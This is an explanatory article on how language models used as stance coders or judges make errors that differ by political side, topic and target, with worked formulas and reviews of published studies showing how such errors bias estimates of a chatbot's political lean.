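# Unequal Stance-Coding Errors Across Political Sides and Targets in Language Models

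## Stance coding by language models and what unequal error means

Stance coding is the task of recording what position a text takes toward a politician, party, policy or claim. Political scientists have long paid people to do this work, and many now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models code news articles, speeches, social media posts and the output of other models. Researchers use them for this last task because testing whether a chatbot leans left or right involves coding thousands of its answers. Every coder makes mistakes, but if the mistakes fall more heavily on one political side than on the other, the final count may show a leaning that the texts do not have or fail to show one that they do.

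### From an answer to a net lean

In an invented example, a researcher asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The chatbot replies, "A modest rise would probably lift pay at the bottom without eliminating many jobs. Very small firms might need extra time. On balance, an increase seems sensible."

The researcher passes this reply to a second model, with the instruction to label it for, against or neutral toward raising the minimum wage. The second model returns "for". A key that the researcher drew up beforehand lists support for a higher minimum wage as a left-wing position in the United States, so the answer goes down as left. The researcher does the same with 99 other answers on a range of issues and ends up with 48 on the left, 30 on the right and 22 neutral. The net lean is the share of texts coded left minus the share coded right:

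net lean = (48 − 30) / 100 = +0.18

Net lean runs from −1, where every text is on the right, to +1, where every text is on the left. The minimum-wage answer contributes +0.01. If the remark about small firms had changed the label to "neutral", the answer would have contributed nothing and the net lean would be +0.17. If the label had been "against", the net lean would be +0.16.

A text's *stance* is the position it takes toward a particular *target*. For example, "Only a fool would trust Smith over Jones on the border" is against Smith and for Jones, but it takes no clear position on border policy. The *side* is the political camp that a stance on the target belongs to. A *coder* is the language model, or in some studies the person, that assigns the stance labels. A *judge* is a language-model coder that labels another language model's answers.

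Researchers code stance in different ways. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, show a model a politician's post, have it write a reply, and have a separate judge label the reply as support, oppose, neutral or uncertain. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gives each topic two named poles, partly because a plain for-and-against scheme produces positions that almost nobody holds, such as "climate change is good". His judges place each answer on a five-point scale between the poles. He then leaves out refusals, averages the scores and subtracts the midpoint of 3, which yields a lean between −2 and +2. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) skips stance and has models label a news article left, center or right. This saves a step, but the researcher cannot inspect how the model matches stances to sides.

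Most early audits of models' politics needed no judge, because the auditors gave the models questionnaires and counted the options they chose. A popular choice was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, objected that real users seldom put survey questions to a chatbot. They also found that most auditors had to force the models to pick an option, and that answers changed when the models weren't forced, when the question's wording changed slightly, or when the models could reply freely. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) similarly objects that such tests cover "only a narrow slice of everyday use". Chalkidis adds that a model may recognise a questionnaire as a test and answer it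 differently from an ordinary request. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses a questionnaire because it collects millions of responses, and longer answers would take too much computing. But many auditors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now score free text, as Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) do in *IssueBench* with essays and other writing tasks. Free text has to be coded before it can be counted, so the coder's mistakes affect the results.

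### Measuring a coder's errors

A coder's label is right or wrong only relative to a *reference label*, which people usually assign by following written guidelines. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, use the common name "gold label" and recommend that it come from experts or objective criteria, but warn that even careful gold labels contain mistakes. In a typical check, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared an automatic stance classifier with labels that two of its authors assigned by hand to 264 model answers.

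A *confusion matrix* sets out the comparison. For each reference label it shows how often the coder assigned each possible label. Here is one for an invented coder and 300 texts:

| Reference label | Coded left | Coded neutral | Coded right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Neutral | 15 | 80 | 5 | 100 |
| Right | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 115 | 108 | 77 | 300 |

*Recall* runs along a row: of the texts that are truly on the left, what share did the coder place on the left? The answer is 90/100, or 0.90. For the right it is 70/100, or 0.70. These two figures are the coder's *recall by side*. *Precision* runs down a column: of the texts that the coder placed on the left, what share belong there? That gives 90/115, or 0.78, for the left and 70/77, or 0.91, for the right. *F1* combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

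F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.84 for the left and 0.79 for the right. Many studies report only macro F1, the average of F1 over all labels, which is 0.80 here.

The two F1 scores are similar, yet the coder misses three times as many right texts as left ones. The coder assigns the label "left" more readily than "right", so the left has high recall and mediocre precision, while the right has the reverse. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it comes out nearly the same for both sides. The direction of the errors also matters, because the coder labeled ten right texts as left but only two left texts as right.

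*Symmetric noise* is error that turns left into right as often as right into left. *Differential misclassification* is error whose rate or direction depends on the side, topic or target of the text. The coder in the table makes many errors of this second kind. Symmetric noise only shrinks an estimated leaning toward zero, but differential misclassification can create a leaning or cancel one. Fang and colleagues similarly distinguish random error, which scatters labels unpredictably, from systematic error, which pushes them in a consistent direction, for example on certain topics.

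Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, reveals even less than F1. Suppose that 90 of 100 texts are on the left and a coder answers "left" every time. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its recall on the right is zero. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

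The coder that always answers "left" has a chance agreement of 0.90 and so a kappa of 0. For the 300 texts in the table, accuracy is 0.80, chance agreement is one third, and kappa is 0.70. Like accuracy, kappa does not break the errors down by side, and Fang and colleagues recommend that researchers also report precision and recall for each label.

Researchers also use kappa and similar statistics to measure agreement between two coders without using reference labels. A high value then means that the coders agree, but they may agree on a wrong label. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, points out that models may have the same bias because they learned from much of the same data, and that comparing them only with one another cannot reveal it.

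### Side, label, topic and target

The coder in the table does worse on right-wing texts, but the table cannot show why. The coder's errors might depend on the side of the text, the label (for or against), the topic, or the person or party the text names.

Side and label are easy to mix up, because "for" has no fixed political colour. In the United States, support for a higher minimum wage counts as left and support for tighter border controls counts as right. Agreement with "the rich are too highly taxed", one of the propositions in the Political Compass Test, is a right-wing answer. Now suppose that a study covers the minimum wage and border controls, with equal numbers of texts for and against each. Three invented coders, each with a single weakness, would have these recalls:

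| Weakness of the coder | For a higher wage (left) | Against a higher wage (right) | For tighter borders (right) | Against tighter borders (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses "against" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Misses the right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Poor on border texts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On the minimum wage alone, the coder that misses "against" and the coder that misses the right both find 90 percent of the left texts and 70 percent of the right ones. A researcher who looked only at this issue could accuse either of political bias. Over the minimum wage and border texts together, the coder that misses "against" has a recall of 0.80 on each side, while the coder that misses the right still has a recall of 0.90 on the left and 0.70 on the right.

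When "for" is the left-wing answer on most of a study's issues, an error tied to the label can look like an error tied to the political side. A coder may mislabel opposition for reasons unrelated to politics. People often express opposition through sarcasm or praise for an alternative, and the coder may be bad at recognizing both. Researchers can test for this by stating the same issue in two opposite ways. A text that is for "raising the minimum wage" is against "keeping the minimum wage where it is", so the correct label changes but the text's political side doesn't. If the errors stay concentrated on the same label under both wordings, politics is not the cause.

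Language models can also shift strong stances toward neutral. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) treats this as a directional error, separate from a shift toward one ideology. The error is unequal across sides only if models wrongly code more texts from one side than the other as neutral.

A topic error, like that of the coder in the bottom row, favors neither side as long as both write about the topic equally often. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the right-wing texts and 20 percent of the left-wing ones are about borders, and the rest are about the minimum wage. Recall is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.74 on the right and 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.86 on the left. It is 12 points lower on the right, even though the coder treats both sides identically within each topic.

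The vocabulary of a topic can also cause problems. Chalkidis gives the example of "the severity of climate change", a phrase that may only name a subject but that people and models tend to read as a position. He also cites questions about "the war" in which the war is never identified. If a coder assumes the wrong war, it attaches its label to the wrong target.

A target error occurs when the label depends on the name in a text even though the stance is the same. For example, "She has done more for working families than anyone else in Congress" has the same stance whether "she" is a Democrat or a Republican, but a coder may return "for" more readily with one name than with the other. Researchers look for this with a *swap test*, in which they change only the name, party or speaker in a text and check whether the label changes. A difference between two names may reflect fame rather than party,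 since the coder may handle famous politicians more accurately than obscure ones.

When errors depend on the target's party, a target error looks just like a side error. For example, a coder whose labels are too favorable to Democrats and too unfavorable to Republicans misses criticism of Democrats and praise of Republicans, which are both positions of the right. Texts that argue about a policy without naming anyone can help tell the two apart, since a coder that errs only over names should label them correctly.

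### A model's opinions and its coding errors

Auditors use "political opinions" to mean the positions a model expresses in its own answers. A model's coding errors are the differences between the labels it gives to other people's texts and the reference labels for those texts. Researchers can measure the opinions by asking the model questions, but measuring the errors requires texts with reference labels.

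Some papers nevertheless treat a model's political leanings as a guide to how it will label texts. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) argues that because language models have left-liberal preferences, their judgments may diverge from those of annotators with different views. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chooses three models as judges by their leanings: the one furthest right in an initial test, the one furthest left, and one near the centre. Chalkidis makes the strongest claim, writing that a judge's leanings are "not separable from its labels". He therefore combines judges from developers in China, the European Union and the United States, but concedes that this does not guarantee diversity of stance.

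These are reasonable precautions, but the inference behind them is weak. A committed socialist can still see that an editorial opposes the minimum wage. A model's opinions also don't determine which way its errors would go. A model whose answers lean left might code vague texts as agreeing with those answers, and so count too many texts as left. It might equally code mild left-wing claims as neutral, as if they were common sense, and so count too few. These errors would shift the net lean in opposite directions. A model with no detectable leaning could still miss one side's stances more often, perhaps because its training data contained fewer examples of that side's idiom.

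A model's opinions can still matter. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) notes that telling a model to adopt a political role can change the threshold at which it assigns a label in sensitive tasks. This does not show whether a model's default opinions have the same effect. Gara seems about right that political leanings do not make a model useless as a rater but do make agreement among models suspect, and that only comparison with human judgments can settle the matter.

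*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) addresses the same problem in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. Researchers had measured bias in the embeddings and "assumed, but not confirmed" that it would carry over to the applications built on them. The paper recommends testing the application directly. For a stance coder, that means giving it texts from both sides with known labels and counting the errors on each side.

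## How unequal error rates shift an estimate of leaning

A researcher who knows how often a coder errs on each side can calculate the effect on the net lean. In the simplest case, every text is truly left or right, and the coder must choose between those two labels.

### Two sides and two error rates

Let L and R be the true shares of left and right texts, so that L + R = 1 and the true lean is L − R. The coder reads a fraction *a* of the left texts as right and a fraction *b* of the right texts as left. On average it will report these shares:

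coded left = (1 − a) × L + b × R

coded right = a × L + (1 − b) × R

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the observed lean:

observed lean = (1 − 2a) × L − (1 − 2b) × R

Because L and R add up to 1, L equals (1 + true lean) / 2 and R equals (1 − true lean) / 2. Putting these into the last line and collecting terms gives

observed lean = (1 − a − b) × true lean + (b − a)

The factor (1 − a − b) shrinks the true lean. The term (b − a) is the offset, the net lean the coder produces for a balanced set of texts.

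*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. Its version predicts the share of answers marked correct from the true share and the judge's two recalls. Replacing "correct" with "left" and converting shares to leans gives the formula above. When *a* and *b* are known, the formula can also be solved for the true lean.

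If a balanced model gives 500 left and 500 right answers, a coder with a = 0.05 and b = 0.15 labels 25 left answers as right and 75 right answers as left. The coder reports 550 left and 450 right answers, a net lean of +0.10, even though it labels 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, an accuracy of 90 percent. A coder with a = b = 0.10 has the same accuracy on these answers but reports a net lean of zero.

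The next table applies both coders to models with other leanings.

| True lean | Observed, a = b = 0.10 | Observed, a = 0.05 and b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.18 |
| +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| +0.80 | +0.64 | +0.74 |

With unequal errors, a model that leans slightly right is measured as leaning slightly left. A model at +0.50 is measured correctly. A model at +0.80 looks less left-leaning than it is, even though this coder favors the label "left", because the model gives the coder few right-leaning answers to misread and many left-leaning ones. Lee and colleagues locate the turning point at a true share of left-leaning answers of b / (a + b), which is 0.75 here, or a lean of +0.50. The coder overstates how far left a model leans below that point and understates it above.

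A coder can estimate a share correctly by luck if the true share in the sample happens to match the coder's turning point. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, which tested three small open models as coders of tweets, has an example from hate speech, where the labels are "hateful" and "not hateful". A model called Zephyr missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled 23.9 percent of the others as hateful, yet it estimated the share of hate speech at 43.0 percent, exactly the true figure. *Two Wrongs, No Right* calls this an accidental cancellation. The turning point for those error rates is 0.239 / (0.239 + 0.316) = 0.43, so the match depended on the mix of tweets in that sample. With the same error rates, Zephyr would estimate 28 percent for a collection containing 10 percent hate speech. A researcher who checks a coder only by comparing totals on one sample can't detect this problem.

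### Symmetric noise also biases

Symmetric noise shrinks the observed lean and so makes a partisan model look more moderate, though researchers often treat it as harmless. With a = b = 0.10 the observed lean is 80 percent of the true lean, and with a = b = 0.25 it is half.

This matters when an auditor wants to know how far a model leans, or whether it stays within a limit. Suppose the auditor accepts any net lean between −0.10 and +0.10. A model with a true lean of +0.15 would pass if the coder had a = b = 0.20, because the observed lean would be +0.09. Differences in coder quality can also reverse a ranking when different teams audit different models. A model with a true lean of +0.60 would score +0.36 with that coder, below a model with a true lean of +0.40 measured without error.

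So symmetric noise is a safe kind of error only for someone who wants to avoid false accusations. It makes false acquittals more likely.

### More answers do not remove the offset

Sampling error falls as the number of answers grows. For a set that is close to balanced, the standard error of the net lean is about 1 / √n, where n is the number of independent answers. The offset doesn't depend on n at all. For the balanced model and the coder with a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, a typical study would report the following:

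| Answers | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.10 to +0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | +0.04 to +0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | +0.08 to +0.12 |

Only the smallest study's interval includes the true leaning, which is zero. With 10,000 answers, the researcher would be almost certain of a leaning that doesn't exist. Fang and colleagues note more generally that systematic error misleads "even in large samples". This is a problem for audits of chatbots, because answers and labels from language models are cheap and large samples are easy to get.

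Running the coder several times on each text and taking the majority label doesn't solve the problem either. Fang and colleagues recommend this for smoothing out random fluctuations in a model's output. If the coder mislabels the same sarcastic post on every run, the majority label is wrong.

### Losing one side to neutral

Most stance studies include a neutral label, which lets a coder create a leaning without ever confusing left with right. Suppose 40 percent of the texts are on the left, 40 percent on the right and 20 percent neutral. The coder labels 5 percent of the left texts and 20 percent of the right texts neutral, and labels the rest correctly. It then reports 38 percent left, 32 percent right and 30 percent neutral, a false lean of +0.06 toward the left.

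If the researcher drops the neutral texts and computes the lean from the rest, the figure rises to (38 − 32) / 70, or +0.09. Dropping them does help when the coder mislabels the same fraction of each side's texts as neutral, because the lean among the remaining texts is then correct, whereas the lean over all texts shrinks.

With three labels, more kinds of error contribute to the offset. Let *u* and *v* be the fractions of left and right texts that the coder labels neutral, and let *c* and *d* be the fractions of neutral texts that it labels left and right. If each side makes up a share S of the texts and the neutral ones a share N, then

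offset = S × [2(b − a) + (v − u)] + N × (c − d)

Mislabeling a right text as left shifts the net lean twice as much as mislabeling it as neutral, because the text leaves one side's total and joins the other's. The invented coder from the first section coded a balanced set of 100 left, 100 neutral and 100 right texts. It reported 115 left and 77 right, a net lean of +0.127. Texts that it put on the opposite side accounted for 0.053 of this, so a researcher who checked only for confusion between left and right would have missed more than half of the lean. The rest came from labeling more right than left texts neutral (0.040) and labeling neutral texts left more often than right (0.033).

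In real data, models can code a large share of opinionated texts as neutral. In a set of 280 tweets about abortion in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, people had labeled 67.5 percent "against", 16.4 percent "favor" and 16.1 percent "none". Zephyr labeled only 27.9 percent "against", and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9 percent that way. All three models used "none" too often. Changing the instructions didn't fix this. The best result was 53.9 percent "against", from Mistral when it could reason before answering.

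These models have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the loss may be a different size in those systems. A fall in one side's total also doesn't prove that the error rates were unequal. There were four times as many tweets against as in favor, so a coder that lost the same fraction of each would still lose four times as many "against" tweets. That would shrink the lean without reversing it. A researcher needs the recall for each side to determine whether the error rates were unequal.

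### When errors cancel across issues

A coder that over-reads "for" might label 20 percent of the texts against any proposal as being for it and make no other mistakes. On the minimum wage, it would code some right-leaning texts as left-leaning, giving an offset of +0.20. On tighter border controls, it would code some left-leaning texts as right-leaning, giving an offset of −0.20. If half of the texts concern each issue, the two offsets cancel.

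If "for" is the left-wing position for a fraction *f* of the texts, this coder's offset is 0.20 × (2*f* − 1), which is +0.08 at *f* = 0.7 and zero at *f* = 0.5. A researcher can therefore protect an overall estimate against this error by balancing the list of issues or by stating each issue in two opposite ways.

The offsets cancel only if the coder over-reads "for" equally often on both kinds of issue. Even then, the shrinkage remains, so a true lean of +0.50 would come out at +0.40, and the results for single issues stay wrong. Someone using this coder's labels might report that a balanced chatbot leans left on wages and right on immigration, and readers could easily mistake this for a coherent populist outlook.

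### When errors cancel across models

Many audits compare models with one another. If the coder has the same *a* and *b* for both models, the offset appears in both estimates and drops out of the difference:

observed difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, models with true leanings of +0.30 and +0.10 get estimates of +0.34 and +0.18. Both estimates are too high, but their order is right, and the difference of 0.16 is only somewhat smaller than the true 0.20.

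However, it is a strong assumption that the coder has the same error rates on both models. One chatbot may state its position in the first sentence, while another states it only after many qualifications. Suppose that two models are both balanced, but the coder has a = 0.05 and b = 0.15 on the first and a = 0.15 and b = 0.05 on the second. The estimated leaning is then +0.10 for the first and −0.10 for the second. The estimated difference between them is 0.20, twice the error in either estimate, although the true difference is zero.

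Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found something similar with real judges. He compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Two other models judged whether each response was correct. The same arithmetic applies to this nonpolitical task, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the two labels, and an exam has the advantage of an answer key.

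In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by adding its recall on correct answers to its recall on incorrect ones and subtracting 1. This is the factor (1 − a − b) in the formula, and when it is zero, the verdicts carry no information. For one judge it was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and for the other it was 0.53 and 0.18. Both judges underrated Gemma 3 and overrated Qwen 2.5, so each judge's errors on the two models added together in the comparison.

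The mathematics result is perhaps more worrying, because the difference in judge quality between the two models was so small that it could be chance. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points more accurate, but the judges' scores put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, and both intervals excluded zero. Similarly, when two chatbots have nearly the same leaning, small differences in how accurately the coder classifies their answers can determine which one appears further left.

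### Differences between groups of texts

Researchers often relate stance to another variable, such as the speaker's party or the language of the prompt. They usually use a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with other variables. With only two groups and no other variables, a linear regression gives the difference between the group averages.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, work out what happens when a model's errors differ between the groups. They write about models that stand in for survey respondents, but the result holds equally for coders. Let the model's average error be +δ/2 in the first group and −δ/2 in the second. With groups of equal size, the errors average zero overall. The estimated difference is nevertheless

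estimated difference = true difference + δ

For example, a chatbot's answers might have a true lean of +0.10 in both English and Spanish. If the coder errs by +0.04 on the English answers and by −0.04 on the Spanish ones, the estimated overall lean would still be correct at +0.10, but the researcher would wrongly report that the chatbot is 0.08 further left in English.

In the two-side formula, the coder's average error on a group of texts is the offset minus (*a* + *b*) times the group's true lean. If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, the offset cancels and δ is −(*a* + *b*) times the true difference, which is shrinkage. If they differ, the offset doesn't cancel, and δ can have either sign. The same logic applies in a simulation by Fang and colleagues, where the errors are in the scores that a regression uses to predict an outcome. Adding one point to every score left the estimated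 slope at 0.49, close to the true 0.50, while random errors cut it to 0.29.

High label accuracy gives little protection against error in the estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which labels that were 90 percent accurate produced an estimate that was off by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

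*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated three coders to compare random errors with unequal ones. The coders read 10,000 invented medical records and noted whether each patient had a side effect. The goal was to estimate how much a new antibiotic raised the risk of that side effect, and the true effect was 1.0 on the regression scale.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
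|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two had nearly the same accuracy, but their estimates erred in opposite directions. The same can happen in a stance study, with support for a bill in place of the side effect and membership of a party in place of the antibiotic. A coder that misses support more often among that party's members than among other people will understate how much more the members support the bill.

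Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight language models in place of the human coders. The first was a trial of a literacy program with 5,494 pupils in American elementary schools. The program had an effect of 0.44 when humans graded the pupils' essays, and 0.19 to 0.35 when the models did. Simple noise does not seem to explain the lower estimates, because the model that agreed best with the human graders did not come closest to their result. That model, gpt-oss-120B, had a correlation of 0.73 with the human grades but produced a rather modest effect. The largest of the eight effects came from Gemma-3-27B, which had a correlation of 0.65.

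The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Labels from crowd workers had given a difference of about 0.24 in favor of good news. Some of the eight models reproduced this result, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite one, with officials more likely to appear as the cause of bad news. Changing only the coder reversed the finding, a danger that Baumann and colleagues (2025) include in what they call "LLM hacking".

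The Russian case is the better evidence for unequal error. If the coder was better than chance, symmetric noise at the same rate in good and bad news would have shrunk the difference but could not have reversed it. Which coders were wrong is less clear. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news items, which suggests that they applied different definitions of "attributed to officials", and the crowd workers' reading is also open to question.

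### Texts without a label

A coder can also distort an estimate by leaving texts out. It may refuse posts that contain slurs or calls for violence, or answer "unknown" when a text is hard to read. If this happens more often on one side, the remaining texts give a false lean even when every label is correct. Suppose a coder labels 95 percent of the left texts and 80 percent of the right texts in a balanced set. The lean among the labeled texts is (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 + 0.80), or +0.09. The calculation and result are the same as in the earlier example, where texts were mislabeled as neutral and then dropped.

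Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this effect in a different task, guessing people's race from their names. They used 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. Among voters in the four main racial categories, 89.3 percent of the labels from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, were correct, the highest share of any tool. But it labeled only 50.5 percent of those voters. On the voters that both labeled, an older program called pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0 percent.

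Haiku left 75 percent of Black voters without a label, compared with 18 percent of Hispanic voters. Its labels put the Black share of the sample at 9.7 percent, but the true share was 25 percent. The share of names labeled also depended on the instructions. In a trial with 200 names, describing the task as academic research raised that share from 50 to 82 percent but lowered accuracy on the labeled names from 80 to 61 percent.

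The missing labels affected comparisons too. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Because Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's race, they could split the error into two parts:

total error = (estimate from the coder's labels − estimate from true labels for the same voters) + (estimate from true labels for those voters − true value for everyone)

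The first part is misclassification and the second is selection, which accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years. Haiku had answered "unknown" mainly for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were too young on average. Giving them more weight in the analysis wouldn't help, since they would still be too young. A stance coder could cause the same problem by refusing to label right-wing posts about immigration while labeling those about taxes. Even if weighting restored the correct number of right-wing posts, the sample would misrepresent what the right was writing about.

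Haiku's labels erred in the other direction on party registration. Of the Black voters, 73.3 percent were registered Democrats, compared with 20.4 percent of the White voters, a gap of 53 points. Haiku's labels understated this gap by 19 points, and every other tool's understated it by more. When Pipal and colleagues used pyethnicity's labels where Haiku's were missing, the error in the age gap almost vanished, but the error in the registration gap grew to 26 points. They present these magnitudes, which come from one state and two outcomes, as proof that such selection can occur, not as general estimates.

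Researchers can also produce this effect by dropping texts on which coders disagree. Suppose a set has 500 left and 500 right texts, and coders dispute 10 percent of the left ones and 30 percent of the right ones, perhaps because the right-wing authors use more irony. Dropping the disputed texts leaves 450 left and 350 right, a lean of +0.125.

If the researcher drops disputed texts only from the reference set, the problem is harder to notice. Suppose the coder correctly labels 95 percent of the undisputed texts on both sides but only 60 percent of the disputed ones, assuming those have a correct label at all. A check on the undisputed texts gives a recall of 0.95 for each side and so shows no unequal error. On the full set, recall is 0.915 for the left and 0.845 for the right, which gives an offset of +0.07 if there are only two labels.

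## Left-coded and right-coded stances in three US datasets

*Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) is an early comparison of how well language models code left-wing and right-wing stances. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then at ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its results are a poor guide to current coders, but the difficulties in interpreting the scores would be the same with any model.

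### Texts, models and prompts

Ng and colleagues reused three American datasets in which people had already labeled the stances. They then assigned the stances to sides.

| Dataset | Texts | Counted as left | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL | News articles from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, 2010 to 2019 | Articles labeled liberal or left (170) | Articles labeled conservative or right (153) |
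| SemEval-2016 | Tweets | For "climate change is real", Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement or legal abortion (639) | Against any of these, or against atheism (1,342) |
| Elections-2016 | Tweets about candidates in the 2016 presidential election | For Clinton or against Donald Trump (690) | For Trump or against Clinton (1,111) |

The three datasets gave 1,499 left-coded and 2,606 right-coded stances. The coders were GPT-3.5 and seven open models: two sizes of Falcon, two of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, and versions of T5 and UL2 trained to follow instructions. The largest open model had 40 billion parameters.

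Each model coded the texts under four prompts. The "task-only" prompt asked whether a statement was for, against or neutral, without naming a target. The "task + context" prompt named the target and described the statement as a social media post. The third, a chain-of-thought prompt, had the model explain the stance step by step before choosing a label. The fourth, which Ng and colleagues designed themselves, had the model explain whether the statement was politically left, center or right before reasoning about the stance.

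Naming the target in the prompt helped on all three datasets, and most on SemEval-2016, where the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.57. This is unsurprising, because an anti-abortion tweet is against legal abortion but in favor of a ban, and the first prompt didn't specify which was the target.

The score was micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before computing F1. When each text has one correct label and gets one answer, micro-F1 is the share of correct answers. That share for the left-coded texts alone is the coder's recall on the left.

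### Large gaps within datasets, small ones on average

The preprint prints a left score and a right score for each model, prompt and dataset. These are some of the pairs, under the preprint's own headings:

| Dataset | Model and prompt | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASIL | Llama 2 13B, chain-of-thought | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| BASIL | GPT-3.5, task + context | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| SemEval-2016 | Falcon 7B, task + context | 0.76 | 0.36 |
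| SemEval-2016 | GPT-3.5, task-only | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Elections-2016 | Falcon 40B, task + context | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Elections-2016 | GPT-3.5, task + context | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Eight models and four prompts make 32 model-prompt pairs per dataset. In BASIL, the left score is higher in 31 pairs, with an average gap of 9 points. In SemEval-2016, it is higher in 29, with an average gap of 23 points. In Elections-2016, the right score is higher in 24, with an average gap of 20 points in favor of the right.

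Because the gaps point in different directions across the three datasets, they largely cancel when averaged. The preprint reports average gaps per model from −0.067 for UL2 to +0.089 for GPT-3.5, where a positive figure means better performance on the right. An average near zero does not show that a model codes both sides equally well. Llama 2 13B averages −0.011, but its printed scores are higher for the left by 11 points in BASIL and 18 in SemEval-2016, and higher for the right by 26 in Elections-2016. In a study that used the model on only one of these kinds of text, the gap would not cancel.

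The effect of unequal recall on a net lean depends on how the model labels the texts it misses. Falcon 7B's recalls of 0.76 and 0.36 would shift the net lean of a half-left, half-right set by +0.20 if the model labeled every missed text neutral, and by +0.40 if it gave every missed text the opposite label. Both shifts are larger than many of the leanings auditors try to measure.

The sign of these offsets is uncertain, however, because the preprint is inconsistent about which side's stances the models code more accurately. According to the table's headings, the models do better on left-coded stances in SemEval-2016 and right-coded stances in Elections-2016, but the text gives the reverse. The test statistics don't resolve this, because their signs match the headings only if the subtraction was right minus left in BASIL and left minus right in the other two datasets. The published abstract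 reports a significant difference without naming the favored side. The study therefore supports the existence of a gap in these two datasets, but doesn't establish which side it favors.

### What the significance tests can support

Ng and colleagues used one-sample t-tests to check whether the average gap was further from zero than chance would plausibly explain. The t-statistics, which are the average gap divided by its standard error, were 10.2, 9.0 and 19.9 for the datasets as wholes, with p-values as small as 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. They also report a significant gap for every model.

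All eight model-level t-statistics are positive, between 4.4 and 6.5, but the average gap is negative for five of the eight models. This is inconsistent, because t in a one-sample test always has the same sign as the average. The tests most likely used the absolute value of each gap. The absolute values of Llama 2 13B's twelve printed gaps give t = 4.7, close to the reported 4.87, while the signed gaps give t = 0.1.

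Testing absolute gaps will show apparent bias in almost any coder, because an unbiased coder will still do slightly better on one side by luck, and taking the absolute value makes every such difference positive. BASIL has only 170 left and 153 right articles, so luck alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 4 points.

Even a test on signed gaps would overstate the certainty, because it would treat the 32 scores as independent observations. All 32 pairs in a dataset come from the same texts. If a few dozen of the right-coded tweets are hard to interpret, every model will make more errors on them under every prompt, and all the gaps will move together. The models are also related, since two come from the Falcon family and two from Llama 2. A better test would resample the texts, since the researcher wants to generalize to other texts.

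The gaps in the two tweet datasets are nevertheless too large to be due to chance in the choice of tweets. SemEval-2016 has 639 left and 1,342 right texts, so the standard error of a single model's gap is at most 2.4 points, and many of the gaps exceed 25 points. The standard error is about the same in Elections-2016. In BASIL it is closer to 6 points, so most of the single-model gaps there could be due to chance.

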